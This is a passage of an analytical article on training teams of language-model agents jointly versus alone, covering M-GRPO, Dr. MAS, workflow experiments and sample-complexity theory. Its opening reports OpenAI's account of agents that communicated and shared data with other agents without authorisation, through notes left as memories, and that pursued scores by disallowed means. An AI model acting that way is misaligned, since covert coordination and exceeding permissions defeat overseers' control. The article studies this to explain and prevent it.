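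OpenAI confirms this view in its technical report. It suggests that models learned from the official collaboration tool that working with other agents is worthwhile, and then began to collaborate in episodes where the tool was switched off. This is the imperfect separation between kinds of episode described above. An update that makes a model more likely to seek help from its peers changes weights that it also uses when it is meant to work alone.

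OpenAI bases the claim on reviews of the reasoning that agents recorded during training. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate. This happened with several models, including the one mainly responsible for the July incident, and training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI also found that, during one of the training runs that contributed to that model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant while the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

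These observations show that agents communicated without permission during training, before the July evaluations. The sharp rise in serious cases also fits OpenAI's statement that training reinforced the behaviour. But neither observation shows where the behaviour came from. If multi-agent episodes had kept teaching the model to seek out peers everywhere, the overall rate might have risen during the run, but it stayed flat. The model could have picked up the tendency earlier, in which case the flat rate doesn't count against OpenAI's view.

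The communication could also plausibly have arisen without multi-agent training. According to OpenAI, it often began when one agent left a note as a memory for itself and another agent found it. A capable model might reply to such a note even if it had never trained in a team, because its pretraining text contains many examples of people leaving messages for each other. Reinforcement in the isolated episodes could then have strengthened the habit after a few accidental successes. If so, removing the multi-agent samples would not have prevented it.

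To distinguish the two, OpenAI could train two copies of a small model on the same isolated tasks, add multi-agent episodes for only one of them, and compare how often each tries to communicate without permission. If OpenAI is right, the copy trained with multi-agent episodes should do so more often, and the difference should grow with the fraction of multi-agent samples. OpenAI supports its claim with the reviews of recorded reasoning, not an experiment of this kind. I find the claim plausible because the training rewarded something close to the behaviour that later appeared, but OpenAI states it as a belief.

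The only analysis of the behaviour's origin is OpenAI's own, which the outside investigation did not test. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published an independent report on that investigation with METR, which evaluates AI models. Three investigators, who took no payment from OpenAI, worked at the company for a total of six days. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July and left the earlier incidents from training outside their scope.

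According to 许, Brown thinks the central problem was a mismatch between the models' goals and human goals, and that the multi-agent design was not at fault. This is compatible with OpenAI's account. Multi-agent training may have taught the agents to cooperate, while other parts of training taught them to pursue a high score by means OpenAI had not allowed. Cooperation would then have made an existing problem worse.

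### Training agents to be selective about their peers

OpenAI has responded by changing what it teaches agents about each other. In August, it said it was building reinforcement learning environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others that teach them to stay within their original task and permissions when they meet persuasive peers. The problem these environments address is almost the reverse of the one Brown described, in which models trained to think alone could not make good use of messages.

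The new environments may also need a different reward. A team can succeed because one agent followed an instruction it should have refused, and a reward based only on the team's result would encourage this. To discourage it, the trainer has to also score the agent's conduct. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task, but it does not explain how it combines their scores with any reward for teamwork.

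林 (2026), in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*, reports that OpenAI moved multi-agent work from research into its main products at its developer conference on 29 September. The company now offers customers teams of agents that divide up tasks and collaborate. In August, OpenAI had said that many of its advances in alignment training were already going into its next generation of models, but it did not specify whether these included the new multi-agent environments.

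## M-GRPO: a direct test of training the subagents too

Neither Moonshot nor OpenAI has published a comparison of training only a team's orchestrator with training its subagents too. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), nearly all from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, made that comparison with a much smaller model in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*. They trained three systems to answer questions that require searching the web: a single agent, a team with a frozen subagent, and a team in which both agents learned. Their training method, M-GRPO, extends group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training single models.

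### Group-relative policy optimisation

A trainer that subtracts a baseline from the reward has to get the baseline from somewhere. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict the reward, which is costly for large models. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same task K times and compares the attempts with each other. The advantage of attempt k is

A_k = (R_k − mean(R₁, …, R_K)) / std(R₁, …, R_K)

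where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage.

Hong and colleagues give an answer 0.1 for using the required format and another 0.9 if it is also correct. An answer in an invalid format earns nothing, even if it is right. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question. One is correct, two are wrong but in the required format, and one is in an invalid format. The rewards are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.41.

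| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | +0.7 | +1.72 |
| Wrong, valid format | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.49 |
| Wrong, valid format | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.49 |
| Invalid format | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.74 |

The update makes the actions in the correct attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely. A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rare. If three attempts had been correct and the fourth wrong but in a valid format, each success would have had an advantage of only 0.58.

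If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that answers a question correctly one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43 per cent of the time, so the best training questions are hard ones that the model still answers correctly fairly often. GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can shift the probability of any action, because the attempts come from the model as it was before the update.

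### Separate rewards for the orchestrator and the subagent

The orchestrator, which the paper calls the main agent, has a tool for logical and mathematical reasoning. It can also call the subagent, which searches the web, opens pages and returns a summary. Both agents start as copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, but each then has its own weights. Hong and colleagues argue that sharing weights would stop the agents from specialising, but they did not test this by training a team with shared weights.

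The orchestrator's reward is the one in the example above. The subagent's reward for a report in a valid format is

R_sub = 0.1 · r_format + 0.4 · r_team + 0.5 · r_expert

where r_team is the correctness of the orchestrator's final answer and r_expert is another language model's grade for the subagent's work on its part. Half of the subagent's reward is therefore for doing its own job well.

The effect of the grade is clearest when a good report comes from a failed rollout or a poor one comes from a successful rollout. Suppose the grader gives good reports 0.9 and poor ones 0.2, and a group contains two reports from a successful rollout, one good and one poor, and two from a failed rollout, also one good and one poor.

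| Report | Team's answer | Subagent's reward | Advantage | Advantage from the team's result alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Right | 0.95 | +1.41 | +1 |
| Poor | Right | 0.60 | +0.09 | +1 |
| Good | Wrong | 0.55 | −0.09 | −1 |
| Poor | Wrong | 0.20 | −1.41 | −1 |

If the subagent were rewarded only for the team's result, training would reinforce its poor reports whenever the orchestrator succeeded despite them. With the mixed reward, those reports have almost no effect on training, and neither do good reports that the orchestrator wasted. Hong and colleagues call the balance between the two weights, 0.4 and 0.5, crucial because more weight on the team's result adds noise, while more weight on the grade rewards work that may not help the team. They report no runs with other weights.

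### Eight subagent records from every rollout

The orchestrator can call the subagent twice in one rollout and six times in the next, which gives the subagent's trainer batches of unequal size. M-GRPO therefore uses exactly eight call records per rollout, a number chosen so that about 99 per cent of rollouts have eight calls or fewer. If a rollout has three calls, the trainer adds five randomly chosen copies of their records, and if it has eleven, it drops three at random. Each question has eight rollouts, so the orchestrator trains on 8 records per question and the subagent on 64, some of them copies.

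This gives every rollout the same total weight in the subagent's update. The record from a rollout with one call counts eight times, while each record from a rollout with eight calls counts once. The copying adds some noise, since in a rollout with three calls, one record could count six times and the other two once each. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) weights rollouts equally without copying, by averaging over all the agents in each one, and reports that this also discourages a lead agent from creating more and more subagents without improving the answer.

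The two models train on separate servers. The orchestrator's server scores the final answer, updates the orchestrator and writes the score to a shared database. The subagent's server reads the score, adds the other two parts of the reward and updates the subagent. Policy-gradient training doesn't need gradients to flow from one model to the other, so the servers only have to exchange text and scores. Hong and colleagues nevertheless present separate servers as an obstacle because they prevent that flow.

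An earlier version of the software did not align the agents' records and trained on data from outdated versions of the models. The synchronised version changed both and earned higher rewards in training, but the comparison doesn't show which change helped, and it doesn't cover the benchmarks. The Avalon run improved with no limit on how old its data could be, so fresh data may help without being essential. *JoMoHa* (2026), which trains a model together with a second learner that writes code for the model's harness, also found that coordinating the two learners worked better than just updating both.

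### The three-way comparison

Both agents first trained on easy synthetic questions, mainly to learn the answer format, and then on harder ones that the untrained team had rarely answered correctly. For the frozen-subagent team, Hong and colleagues stopped updating the subagent after the first stage. It had therefore already trained with its orchestrator, so the experiment measures the gain from continuing to train the subagent jointly on hard questions. Freezing it at this point makes the comparison fairer, because a subagent frozen from the start might have lost points just for bad formatting.

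The single agent had the same search and browsing tools as the subagent and went through its own format training. Hong and colleagues tested the models every 25 training steps on GAIA (multi-step tasks for a general assistant), XBench-DeepSearch (open-ended web research), and WebWalkerQA (website navigation).

The jointly trained team scored higher than the team with the frozen subagent on all three benchmarks throughout stage two. Rewards on the training questions followed the same order, with the single agent last. The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't state the size of any gap, so we can rank the setups but can't estimate how much joint training helps.

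Each benchmark score is an average of three test runs of the same trained model. Hong and colleagues don't report repeating the training, so luck in a single training run could have affected every later checkpoint. Small gaps on GAIA can also easily arise by chance. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) reports that a six-question gap between two agents on GAIA's 165 validation questions (76.4 versus 72.7 per cent) was far from statistically significant. The agreement across three benchmarks is more convincing than any single result, though all three test the same pair of trained teams.

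### Other explanations for the gap

Unlike the frozen subagent, the jointly trained one learned from the team's result and from a grader that marked its work on hundreds or thousands of hard subtasks. A developer could provide the grading without joint training, by training the subagent alone on similar subtasks and then freezing it. Hong and colleagues did not include a team built this way, so the experiment shows that a subagent benefits from more training, but not that the training has to involve the team's result.

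The paper's examples don't settle this either. In one, the team had to find where the fish from *Finding Nemo* had appeared as an invasive species after owners released their pets. Before training, the orchestrator left the detail about pet owners out of its instructions, and the team gave the wrong postcode. After training, it included the detail and the team got the answer right. In another example, about a jumbled Rubik's cube, the orchestrator sent the subagent to search the web twice before training. After training, it used its reasoning tool twice and called the subagent once. In both cases, the visible improvement is in the orchestrator's decisions, and training the orchestrator alone could also have produced that improvement.

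The three cases did not use equal computation. The single agent trained on 32 H800 processors, and the jointly trained team on two clusters of 32. Freezing the subagent removes its updates but not its searches, since the orchestrator needs a working subagent in every rollout. Zhang says that freezing subagents takes the least computation, but the reduction depends on how much of the computation goes to updates. In Xu and colleagues' system, where training waits for the slowest rollout, rollouts took up nearly 90 per cent of each training step. If M-GRPO is similar, the team with the frozen subagent and the jointly trained team use about the same computation per step, and unequal computation affects the comparison with the single agent more than the comparison between the teams.

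### Later tests of the same ordering

Hong and colleagues' group had earlier found a similar result in a simulated medical interview. Training the doctor and the patient together gave much better results than training only the doctor, according to AQ-MedAI's *MrlX*, a web page about the training framework that M-GRPO builds on. However, a patient that learns to cooperate may be easier to interview, so a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean a better doctor.

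The closest later test also comes from Ant Group and shares one author with the M-GRPO paper. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained a 124-billion-parameter model in which the orchestrator and up to 16 subagents share weights. Starting from a checkpoint that had already had supervised training, they continued training in three ways: only the orchestrator, all the agents with the same team advantage, and all the agents with "gated" credit.

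Gated credit uses another model to judge whether each subagent's report was helpful, harmful or neutral. Helpful reports never receive a negative advantage, and harmful ones never receive a positive one. The team's reward still depends only on the final answer. In the earlier example, a good report in a failed rollout and a poor one in a successful rollout would both get an advantage of zero, which is close to what M-GRPO's mixed reward gives them.

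| Training | BrowseComp accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| All agents, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| All agents, gated credit | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

Joint training with shared credit again beat training only the orchestrator, but by just 0.61 points. That is about eight of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, a difference well within what chance could produce. Both methods left the model slightly worse than it started. Joint training with gated credit scored 3.10 points above orchestrator-only training and about one point above the starting checkpoint. However, its run lasted 60 updates, compared with 35 for orchestrator-only training and 34 for shared credit. Wu and colleagues used the same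 validation questions to choose checkpoints from all three runs, but the longer run gave them more checkpoints to choose from.

The columns on report quality are more informative than the accuracy scores. Shared credit made helpful reports rarer and harmful ones more common, while training only the orchestrator barely changed the share of helpful reports. This supports Moonshot's worry about ambiguous credit. It also suggests that M-GRPO's grader was important, and that Hong and colleagues might have found a smaller gap if they had rewarded the subagent only for the team's result. The low rate of harmful reports under gated credit is less surprising, because training used the same kind of judgement.

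Xu and colleagues also trained an orchestrator and subagents jointly, with a 4-billion-parameter model in every role. On WideSearch, the trained team scored 40.0 per cent for individual items, against 28.1 per cent for a single agent trained on the same data. When they put the untrained model back into one role at a time, the team did worse than with both roles trained, but it kept a similar part of the gain in either case. The test doesn't support their conclusion that joint training is necessary, because their orchestrator had learned to work with trained subagents. An orchestrator trained from the start with frozen subagents might have adapted to their weaknesses.

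*Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) does include separately trained versions, and it reports that on tool-calling tasks, freezing either the planner or the executor gave worse results than training both. But a team with either one frozen could also do worse than a single agent, since a planner that gives unsuitable instructions can be worse than no planner. This contradicts the lower part of M-GRPO's ranking.

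Wu and colleagues' results point the same way. Before training, their model scored 59.0 per cent on BrowseComp alone and 58.0 per cent with subagents. After joint training with gated credit it scored 66.5 per cent alone and 73.5 per cent with subagents. Dividing the work helped only once the model had learned how to do it. (The 66.5 per cent comes from the jointly trained model working alone, so it isn't the score of a model trained to work alone.)

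### From a 30-billion-parameter team to a frontier one

In most of the later experiments, training both roles beat training only the orchestrator, but the size of the advantage varied and depended on how the subagents got credit. No independent group appears to have repeated the M-GRPO experiment with the same three arrangements.

The ranking may not hold for frontier systems, mainly because their subagents start out much better. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a lot to learn about web research, so its subagents had obvious room to improve with further training. Kimi's frozen subagents came from an extensively trained model with about a trillion parameters. Wu and colleagues' experiment is closer to that situation, because their model already knew how to delegate and search before reinforcement learning began. There, plain joint training added almost nothing over training the orchestrator alone. But their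 model was both larger and better prepared than Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the two papers can't show whether size or preparation reduced the gain.

The number of subagents also matters. In M-GRPO, the orchestrator rarely calls its one subagent model more than eight times per question, while a Kimi swarm can run a hundred subagents at once. With that many, the team's result would be a much noisier measure of the quality of any one report. Grading reports individually avoids some of this noise, but at frontier scale a developer would have to grade a great many reports and would need a grader good enough to judge them.

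Grading also becomes harder outside web research. The questions in all three M-GRPO benchmarks have answers that can be checked, and Wu and colleagues give their judge the correct answer before it assesses each report. When a team builds software over several days, the value of a piece of work may depend on decisions other agents make later, and M-GRPO provides no evidence about that kind of task.

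A university is unlikely to run a direct test at frontier scale because of the cost. Xu and colleagues needed about 3,000 H100 GPU-hours to train their 4-billion-parameter model once. They also had to forbid subagents from creating further subagents, because deeper hierarchies severely destabilised training. Cursor's planners already delegate to other planners, so a developer training such a team jointly would face this instability, which the M-GRPO experiment did not have to solve because it used only one layer of subagents.

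## When joint training beats training agents alone

The M-GRPO experiment did not compare joint training with an obvious alternative, a team made of copies of a model that trained alone. If such a team does as well, a developer can skip joint training and the credit assignment it requires. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* makes this comparison for 36 small jointly trained teams, and the copies of a solo-trained model usually do at least as well.

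### Three workflows, trained together and alone

The researchers gave mathematics and programming problems to Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They arranged the models in three workflows, which are fixed sequences of model calls. The models write text but use no tools, so they are simpler than the agents in commercial products.

In the evaluator–optimiser workflow, a generator answers the problem and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back with criticism. The generator gets up to three attempts at a mathematics problem and two at a programming problem. In the voting workflow, three voters answer independently, and an aggregator picks or combines their answers. In the orchestrator–workers workflow, an orchestrator proposes a plan, three workers each write a solution to the whole problem, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

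Every role received the same reward, 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if not. The researchers trained each workflow both with shared weights and with separate weights for each role, although the three voters or workers always shared theirs. To save memory, they left the original model unchanged and trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to it. They trained 36 teams in total, covering every combination of three workflows, three model sizes, two subjects, and shared or separate weights.

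They also trained a single model on the same problems with the same algorithm, then tested it alone and in every role of each workflow, with no further training. The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter models on mathematics.

| Workflow | Untrained team | Joint training, shared weights | Joint training, separate weights | Solo-trained model in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator–optimiser | 48.2% | 65.8% | 75.2% | 71.9% |
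| Voting | 53.0% | 59.4% | 68.1% | 71.0% |
| Orchestrator–workers | 54.8% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 76.1% |

Only the evaluator–optimiser with separate weights did better when trained jointly than when built from solo-trained copies. On mathematics, the jointly trained team led by 6.7, 9.1 and 3.3 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. On programming, it led by 4.0 and 3.1 points at the two smaller sizes but trailed by 9.0 at the largest, where its training run also ended early. In the voting and orchestrator–workers workflows, the solo-trained model matched or beat the jointly trained team in both subjects. All 36 jointly trained teams beat their untrained versions, so that comparison alone would not show where solo training works as well or better.

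In the voting workflow, joint training mostly taught the aggregator to do what the harness could already do by counting votes. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the trained aggregator scored within about half a point of a plain vote. The voters also learned less than a model trained alone. In the 4-billion-parameter team with shared weights, each voter was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the solo-trained model at the same point in training.

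The team reward explains part of this. Late in the training of one orchestrator–workers team, 62 per cent of the workers' answers hit the length limit, and 43 per cent of those still earned the reward because the team's final answer was right. But when the researchers scored each voter on its own answer, the voters still fell behind the solo-trained model, so better credit assignment alone would not have closed the gap.

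### How the evaluator and generator learned to cooperate

The evaluator–optimiser's advantage came from using another turn to complete unfinished answers, which a model has no incentive to learn when trained alone. Each answer to a mathematics problem was limited to 5,120 tokens. The generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when it was likely to be right, and otherwise to run into the limit and complete the work on the next turn. The evaluator learned to send unfinished answers back.

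In the 4-billion-parameter team, the accuracy of the generator's first attempts fell from 47 per cent before training to 40 per cent near the end, while the team's accuracy rose from 48 to 75 per cent. Solo training would have discouraged the generator from leaving first answers unfinished, because an unfinished answer earns nothing if there is no second turn. As with the searcher and writer, the best behaviour for one role depends on what the other does next.

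The result is weaker evidence for teamwork because simpler methods can also get around a length limit. At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished answer matched the trained evaluator to within noise. The solo-trained model also improved a lot when the researchers let it vote over three answers or write one longer answer. The next table gives accuracy on mathematics, with average tokens per problem in brackets.

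| Model size | Jointly trained evaluator–optimiser | Solo-trained model, vote over three answers | Solo-trained model, one answer of up to 15,360 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.5% (14,100) | 36.9% (10,500) | 34.6% (3,900) |
| 1.7 billion | 57.6% (7,500) | 57.8% (10,000) | 56.4% (4,100) |
| 4 billion | 75.2% (7,600) | 74.0% (8,800) | 76.3% (3,600) |

The jointly trained team scores 2.6 points above the better of the two alternatives at the smallest model size, but 0.2 and 1.1 points below it at the other two. At 4 billion parameters, a single longer answer scores slightly higher than the team and uses less than half as many tokens. The researchers trained each team only once and chose its best checkpoint on the same problems they used for the reported scores, so differences of a point or two mean little. Still, a developer with the largest of these models would have had no practical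 reason to choose the jointly trained team for mathematics.

### Why some teams got worse with more training

The 4-billion-parameter voting team with separate weights reached 68.1 per cent after 100 training steps. By step 215 it had fallen to 54.9 per cent, barely above the untrained team's 53.0. Its success on the training problems fell too, so memorising them doesn't explain the drop.

The number of updates made the decline start earlier. Each of the three voters supplied a full batch of answers, so the software updated the voters' weights three times per training step and the aggregator's only once. As training continued, the voters' word choices became more random and more of their answers hit the length limit. The researchers then trained a single role on its own with the same three updates per step. It declined as well, so the decline didn't require several roles to learn together.

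Merging the three updates into one delayed the decline, though the researchers don't claim that it removed the cause. With this change, the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team passed its earlier peak and finished above the solo-trained model's single answer. This weakens the first table's evidence against joint training, because the other voting and orchestrator–workers teams with separate weights still used three updates per step. Some of them might have caught up with the solo-trained copies if the researchers had merged their updates too.

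Teams with shared weights had a different problem on mathematics, where the roles that write short final decisions dominated the updates and the roles that solve the problems learned slowly. The software averages each output's update over its tokens. In a long solution, the changes from different tokens point in many directions and partly cancel out. If they were independent and equally large, the average over n tokens would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so a 100-token verdict would change the shared weights six times as much as a 3,600-token solution. Giving longer outputs more weight let a 1.7-billion-parameter voting team reach the same level of improvement in 136 steps instead of 281, but its performance later declined too.

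### One baseline for agents that do different jobs

The researchers avoided another source of instability by using a rule from Dr. MAS, a training method that Feng and colleagues published in 2026. The rule is to calculate GRPO's average and standard deviation of rewards separately for each agent, because values calculated over all agents' outputs together can be wrong for an agent whose typical reward differs from the others'.

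Suppose a coder makes 16 attempts at a problem, and a repairer steps in on the four hardest. The team succeeds in 14 attempts, including two of the repairer's four. The average reward across both agents' 20 outputs is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The coder's average is 0.875, and the repairer's is 0.5.

| Agent | Advantage with one baseline: success / failure | Advantage with its own baseline: success / failure |
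|---|---|---|
| Coder | +0.50 / −2.00 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| Repairer | +0.50 / −2.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 |

With a shared baseline, the repairer's average advantage is −0.75 because it gets the hard cases, so training pushes against whatever it did. Giving the repairer its own baseline brings the average to zero, and training then compares its successful repairs with its failed ones. The unwanted push from a shared baseline would cancel out over enough rollouts, because it applies equally to everything the repairer does, but with only four outputs it can outweigh the useful signal.

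The size of the updates also changes. If agent k's rewards have mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, and all the outputs together have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then the agent's average squared advantage is

E[A²] = (σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

For the repairer, this ratio is (0.25 + 0.09) / 0.16, or about 2.1, compared with 1 under its own baseline. The ratio grows as the rest of the team gets better. If the coder made 64 attempts with only the same two failures, the repairer's ratio would be about 8. An agent that rarely acts can therefore receive sudden large updates just as the team becomes reliable. Dr. MAS addresses this instability.

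A separate baseline makes no difference if every agent acts once per attempt and gets the team's reward, because both methods then use the same numbers. It also doesn't solve credit assignment, since a good repair in a failed attempt still gets a negative advantage. The Dr. MAS software helps in a second way by giving every model the same number of updates per training step, which avoids the uneven updates that hastened the voting team's decline.

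AT-GRPO, the training method in *Stronger-MAS*, uses a separate baseline for each turn as well as each agent. An evaluator–optimiser reaches a third attempt only after two rejections, so third attempts succeed less often than first ones. With a baseline for each turn, the trainer compares third attempts only with each other. This makes the groups smaller. If only two of eight rollouts reach a third turn, the trainer has only two rewards to compare. *Stronger-MAS* also tested shared weights against separate weights for each role, and the better choice depended on the task and model size. This agrees with the results from the 36 teams, where separate weights usually did better on mathematics but shared weights did better for the largest orchestrator–workers team, 69.6 to 67.9 per cent.

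### How many examples a team needs

Su and Wu use theory to estimate how many training examples a single agent or a team needs. The team has K agents that take turns writing parts of an answer. The single agent has d trainable parameters, and agent i in the team has dᵢ. Su and Wu assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that parameters and outputs are limited in size, that a small change in the parameters changes the policy only a little, and that the training examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

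The goal is a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best the learner could achieve, with probability at least 1 − δ. The numbers of examples that are enough for this are

N_single = O( [d · log(LB/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε² )

N_independent = O( [max dᵢ · log(γ/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε² )

N_dependent = O( [Σ dᵢ · log(LᵢBᵢ/ε) + log(K/δ)] / (ε/K)² )

B limits the size of the parameters, L combines the length of the output with the policy's sensitivity to its parameters, and γ is the largest of the products LᵢBᵢ. The O notation omits a constant factor. The second formula applies when the reward for each agent's part depends only on that part, and the third applies when the reward also depends on earlier parts.

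The logarithms change slowly, so the main comparison is between d, max dᵢ and K² · Σ dᵢ. If the parts are independent, the team needs only as many examples as its hardest part. When the parts depend on each other, the number of examples grows with the sum of their difficulties, multiplied by K² to allow for early mistakes that spread to later agents.

| Team of four | Independent parts | Dependent parts |
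|---|---|---|
| Each agent has a quarter of the single agent's parameters | 1/4 as many examples | 16 times as many |
| Each agent has as many parameters as the single agent | As many | 64 times as many |

The theory therefore favours a team for work that splits cleanly and a single agent for work in which each step builds on the last. But it gives only upper limits on the number of examples needed. A higher limit for the team doesn't prove that it needs more examples, only that this method can't guarantee success with fewer.

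Su and Wu's theory describes how fast a learner approaches its own best result, but scores in the 36-team experiment also depend on how good that result can be. This explains how joint training could beat solo-trained copies in the evaluator-generator workflow, the only one where it did, without contradicting the theory. The two agents depend heavily on each other, and with two adapters, each as large as the solo model's, the formula allows for up to eight times as many examples. But a generator with second chances can solve problems that exceed the limit on a single answer. The three voters work separately, but they are not independent in the theory's sense because the reward for the final answer isn't an average of three separate scores.

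A developer could also treat dependent parts as if they were independent and train each agent on its own score. Su and Wu define α as the largest gap between the average of those scores and the true reward. The ε² in the formula for independent parts then becomes (ε − 2α)², and the guarantee disappears once 2α reaches ε. If ε is 0.10 and each of four agents has a quarter of the single agent's parameters, the team needs about 0.7 times as many examples as the single agent when α is 0.02 and about 1.6 times as many when α is 0.03, ignoring the logarithms.

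In the earlier example, a searcher that sends short notes scores 0.9 alone and a writer that trusts them scores 0.8, for an average of 0.85, but together they succeed with probability 0.50, so α is 0.35. The theorem then applies only for ε above 0.70, which makes its guarantee too weak to be useful. The separately trained pair ended up 0.30 below the best team.

Su and Wu tested the theory with tiny neural networks on artificial data and with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics. They combined several questions to make tasks with independent parts, and split one solution into thinking and solving to make tasks with dependent parts. As the theory predicted, the team learned faster when the parts were independent, and the single agent learned faster when they were dependent. In the tests on artificial data, however, the specialised agents trained one after another, so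 those results provide little evidence about agents that learn at the same time.

### Tasks that need more than one agent

The three workers in the 36-team experiment all attempted the whole problem, so there was little division of labour to learn. WideSeek-R1, which Xu and colleagues trained with 4-billion-parameter models, is a better test of dividing work because its questions require long lists of facts that different subagents can look up separately. These lookups are close to the independent parts described in the theory. The trained team clearly beat a solo-trained agent working alone, but Xu and colleagues tried only untrained copies in the team's roles. Solo-trained copies would have been a stronger test, since they were not as easy to beat as untrained ones in the 36-team experiment.

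Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams with no orchestrator and no assigned roles. Four copies of one model work at the same time, and each decides when to send messages and when to read them. Every agent receives the same reward,

R = S · (1 − 0.25u)

where S is 1 if at least one agent finds the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and u is the share of the team's token allowance that it used. A team that succeeds on half its allowance earns 0.875. A failed team earns 0 however little it spent, so it gains nothing by giving up early.

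In Jha and colleagues' first task, each of four agents gets a secret number from 1 to 99, and one of them has to submit the full list in order. Sorting is easy, but the agent that submits the list first needs every number. If each transfer succeeds with probability q, a given agent in a team of N has all the numbers with probability qᴺ⁻¹. For q = 0.9, this is 0.73 with four agents and 0.21 with sixteen. The researchers report that teams of eight, twice the size used in training, solved over 25 times as many problems as the strongest baseline. This shows that the agents learned to communicate, but the ratio is so large partly because independent agents have no way to learn each other's numbers.

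The second task is a fairer comparison because one agent could finish it alone. The agents search a branching maze for an exit, each in its own copy, and can tell each other which branches are empty. The baseline is a group of solo-trained agents that search without communicating and succeed if any of them finds the exit. Both groups had the same number of training attempts and the same token allowance per agent. Communication cut repeated searching by nearly half, and the jointly trained teams beat the solo-trained agents by up to 9.4 points.

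This is the clearest evidence here that joint training can teach useful cooperation, because extra computation alone can't explain the result. The researchers also ran six random seeds, whereas the 36-team experiment used one. However, messages are unusually useful in the maze, because a report that a branch is empty is short, easy to trust and immediately helpful to every agent. Few research or programming tasks produce findings like that.

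### A joint training run for about $50

The Hugging Face tutorial *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) repeats the number-sharing task with four copies of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The run takes about five hours on two H200 processors and costs roughly $50. The tutorial's first author put the cost at about $20 in a post on X, according to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026).

oaoage's *TRL* (2026) reports that the team's success rate rose from an average of 6.6 per cent over the first five updates to 82.3 per cent over the last five of 75. The team also used 37.4 per cent fewer tokens per attempt, and the final checkpoint solved 26 of 32 new problems. For comparison, an untrained team that made eight attempts and kept the best reached 37.5 per cent with about 103,000 tokens per problem, while the trained team used about 8,000.

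These results confirm that joint training can teach a small model to communicate with little computation, but they don't compare a team with a single agent. 智东西 reports that later posts in the series will make that comparison, with equal budgets and tasks that one agent can do alone. Such comparisons take much more computation. Xu and colleagues used about 300 times as many processor-hours for one training run. The 36 teams and their control runs took more than 11,000 processor-hours, based on about 235 machine-days on machines with at least two processors each.

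### What could change with larger models

For small models, these experiments support joint training when one agent needs something from another, such as a retry, a secret number or news of a dead end. They give little reason to use it when several agents attempt the same problem and a vote can combine their answers.

Some of the benefit would probably disappear with more capable models. The prompt in Jha and colleagues' number-sharing task includes instructions and example messages, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model rarely follows it. A frontier model could probably follow it without further training, so joint training would add little to the instruction-following that the model had already learned through solo training. The evaluator–optimiser's shrinking lead over solo alternatives also suggests that more capable models benefit less, as does the result from Wu and colleagues' 124-billion-parameter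 model, where joint training with shared credit barely beat orchestrator-only training.

The benefit of joint training could also grow, because large teams only work once their members are reliable. If the chance of a successful transfer rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the chance that a given agent in a team of sixteen gets every number rises from 0.21 to 0.86. More capable models also take on longer tasks, and a slightly longer answer isn't enough to complete a project that doesn't fit in one context. Noam Brown, quoted by Understanding AI, recalled seeing OpenAI's agents begin to talk to each other during multi-agent training. This gives some support to the view that the benefit could grow, since at least some of the behaviour was still new to models that already reasoned well alone.

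The large-scale experiments have not yet shown whether joint training beats training agents alone. Avalon-M1, with 120 billion parameters, improved with joint training, but Jha and colleagues point out that its developers did not show a gain over repeated attempts by a solo model trained on an equal budget. That comparison changed the conclusion for most of the small teams, and it could change it for a large one too.

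## What the cases share and what drives the choice

General Reasoning could train all of Avalon-M1's agents together because it had the weights they all used. Access to weights explains much of the difference between the cases so far. Several cases are still hard to classify because their developers disclose little about training.

| Case | Whose models | Weights the team's outcome updates | Coordination | Documentation |
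|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Research | Anthropic's | None that Anthropic discloses | Written in prompts | Detailed on design, brief on training |
| Cursor's SQLite swarm | Anthropic's, OpenAI's, xAI's and Cursor's | None | Written in prompts and harness | Detailed company report |
| Deep Think | Google's | Undisclosed | Probably learned in part | A few sentences |
| Grok 4 Heavy and Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent | xAI's | Undisclosed | Unclear | A few sentences |
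| OpenAI's Pro models | OpenAI's | None for the Pro setting, unknown for the underlying model | Unclear | System cards confirm the shared weights |
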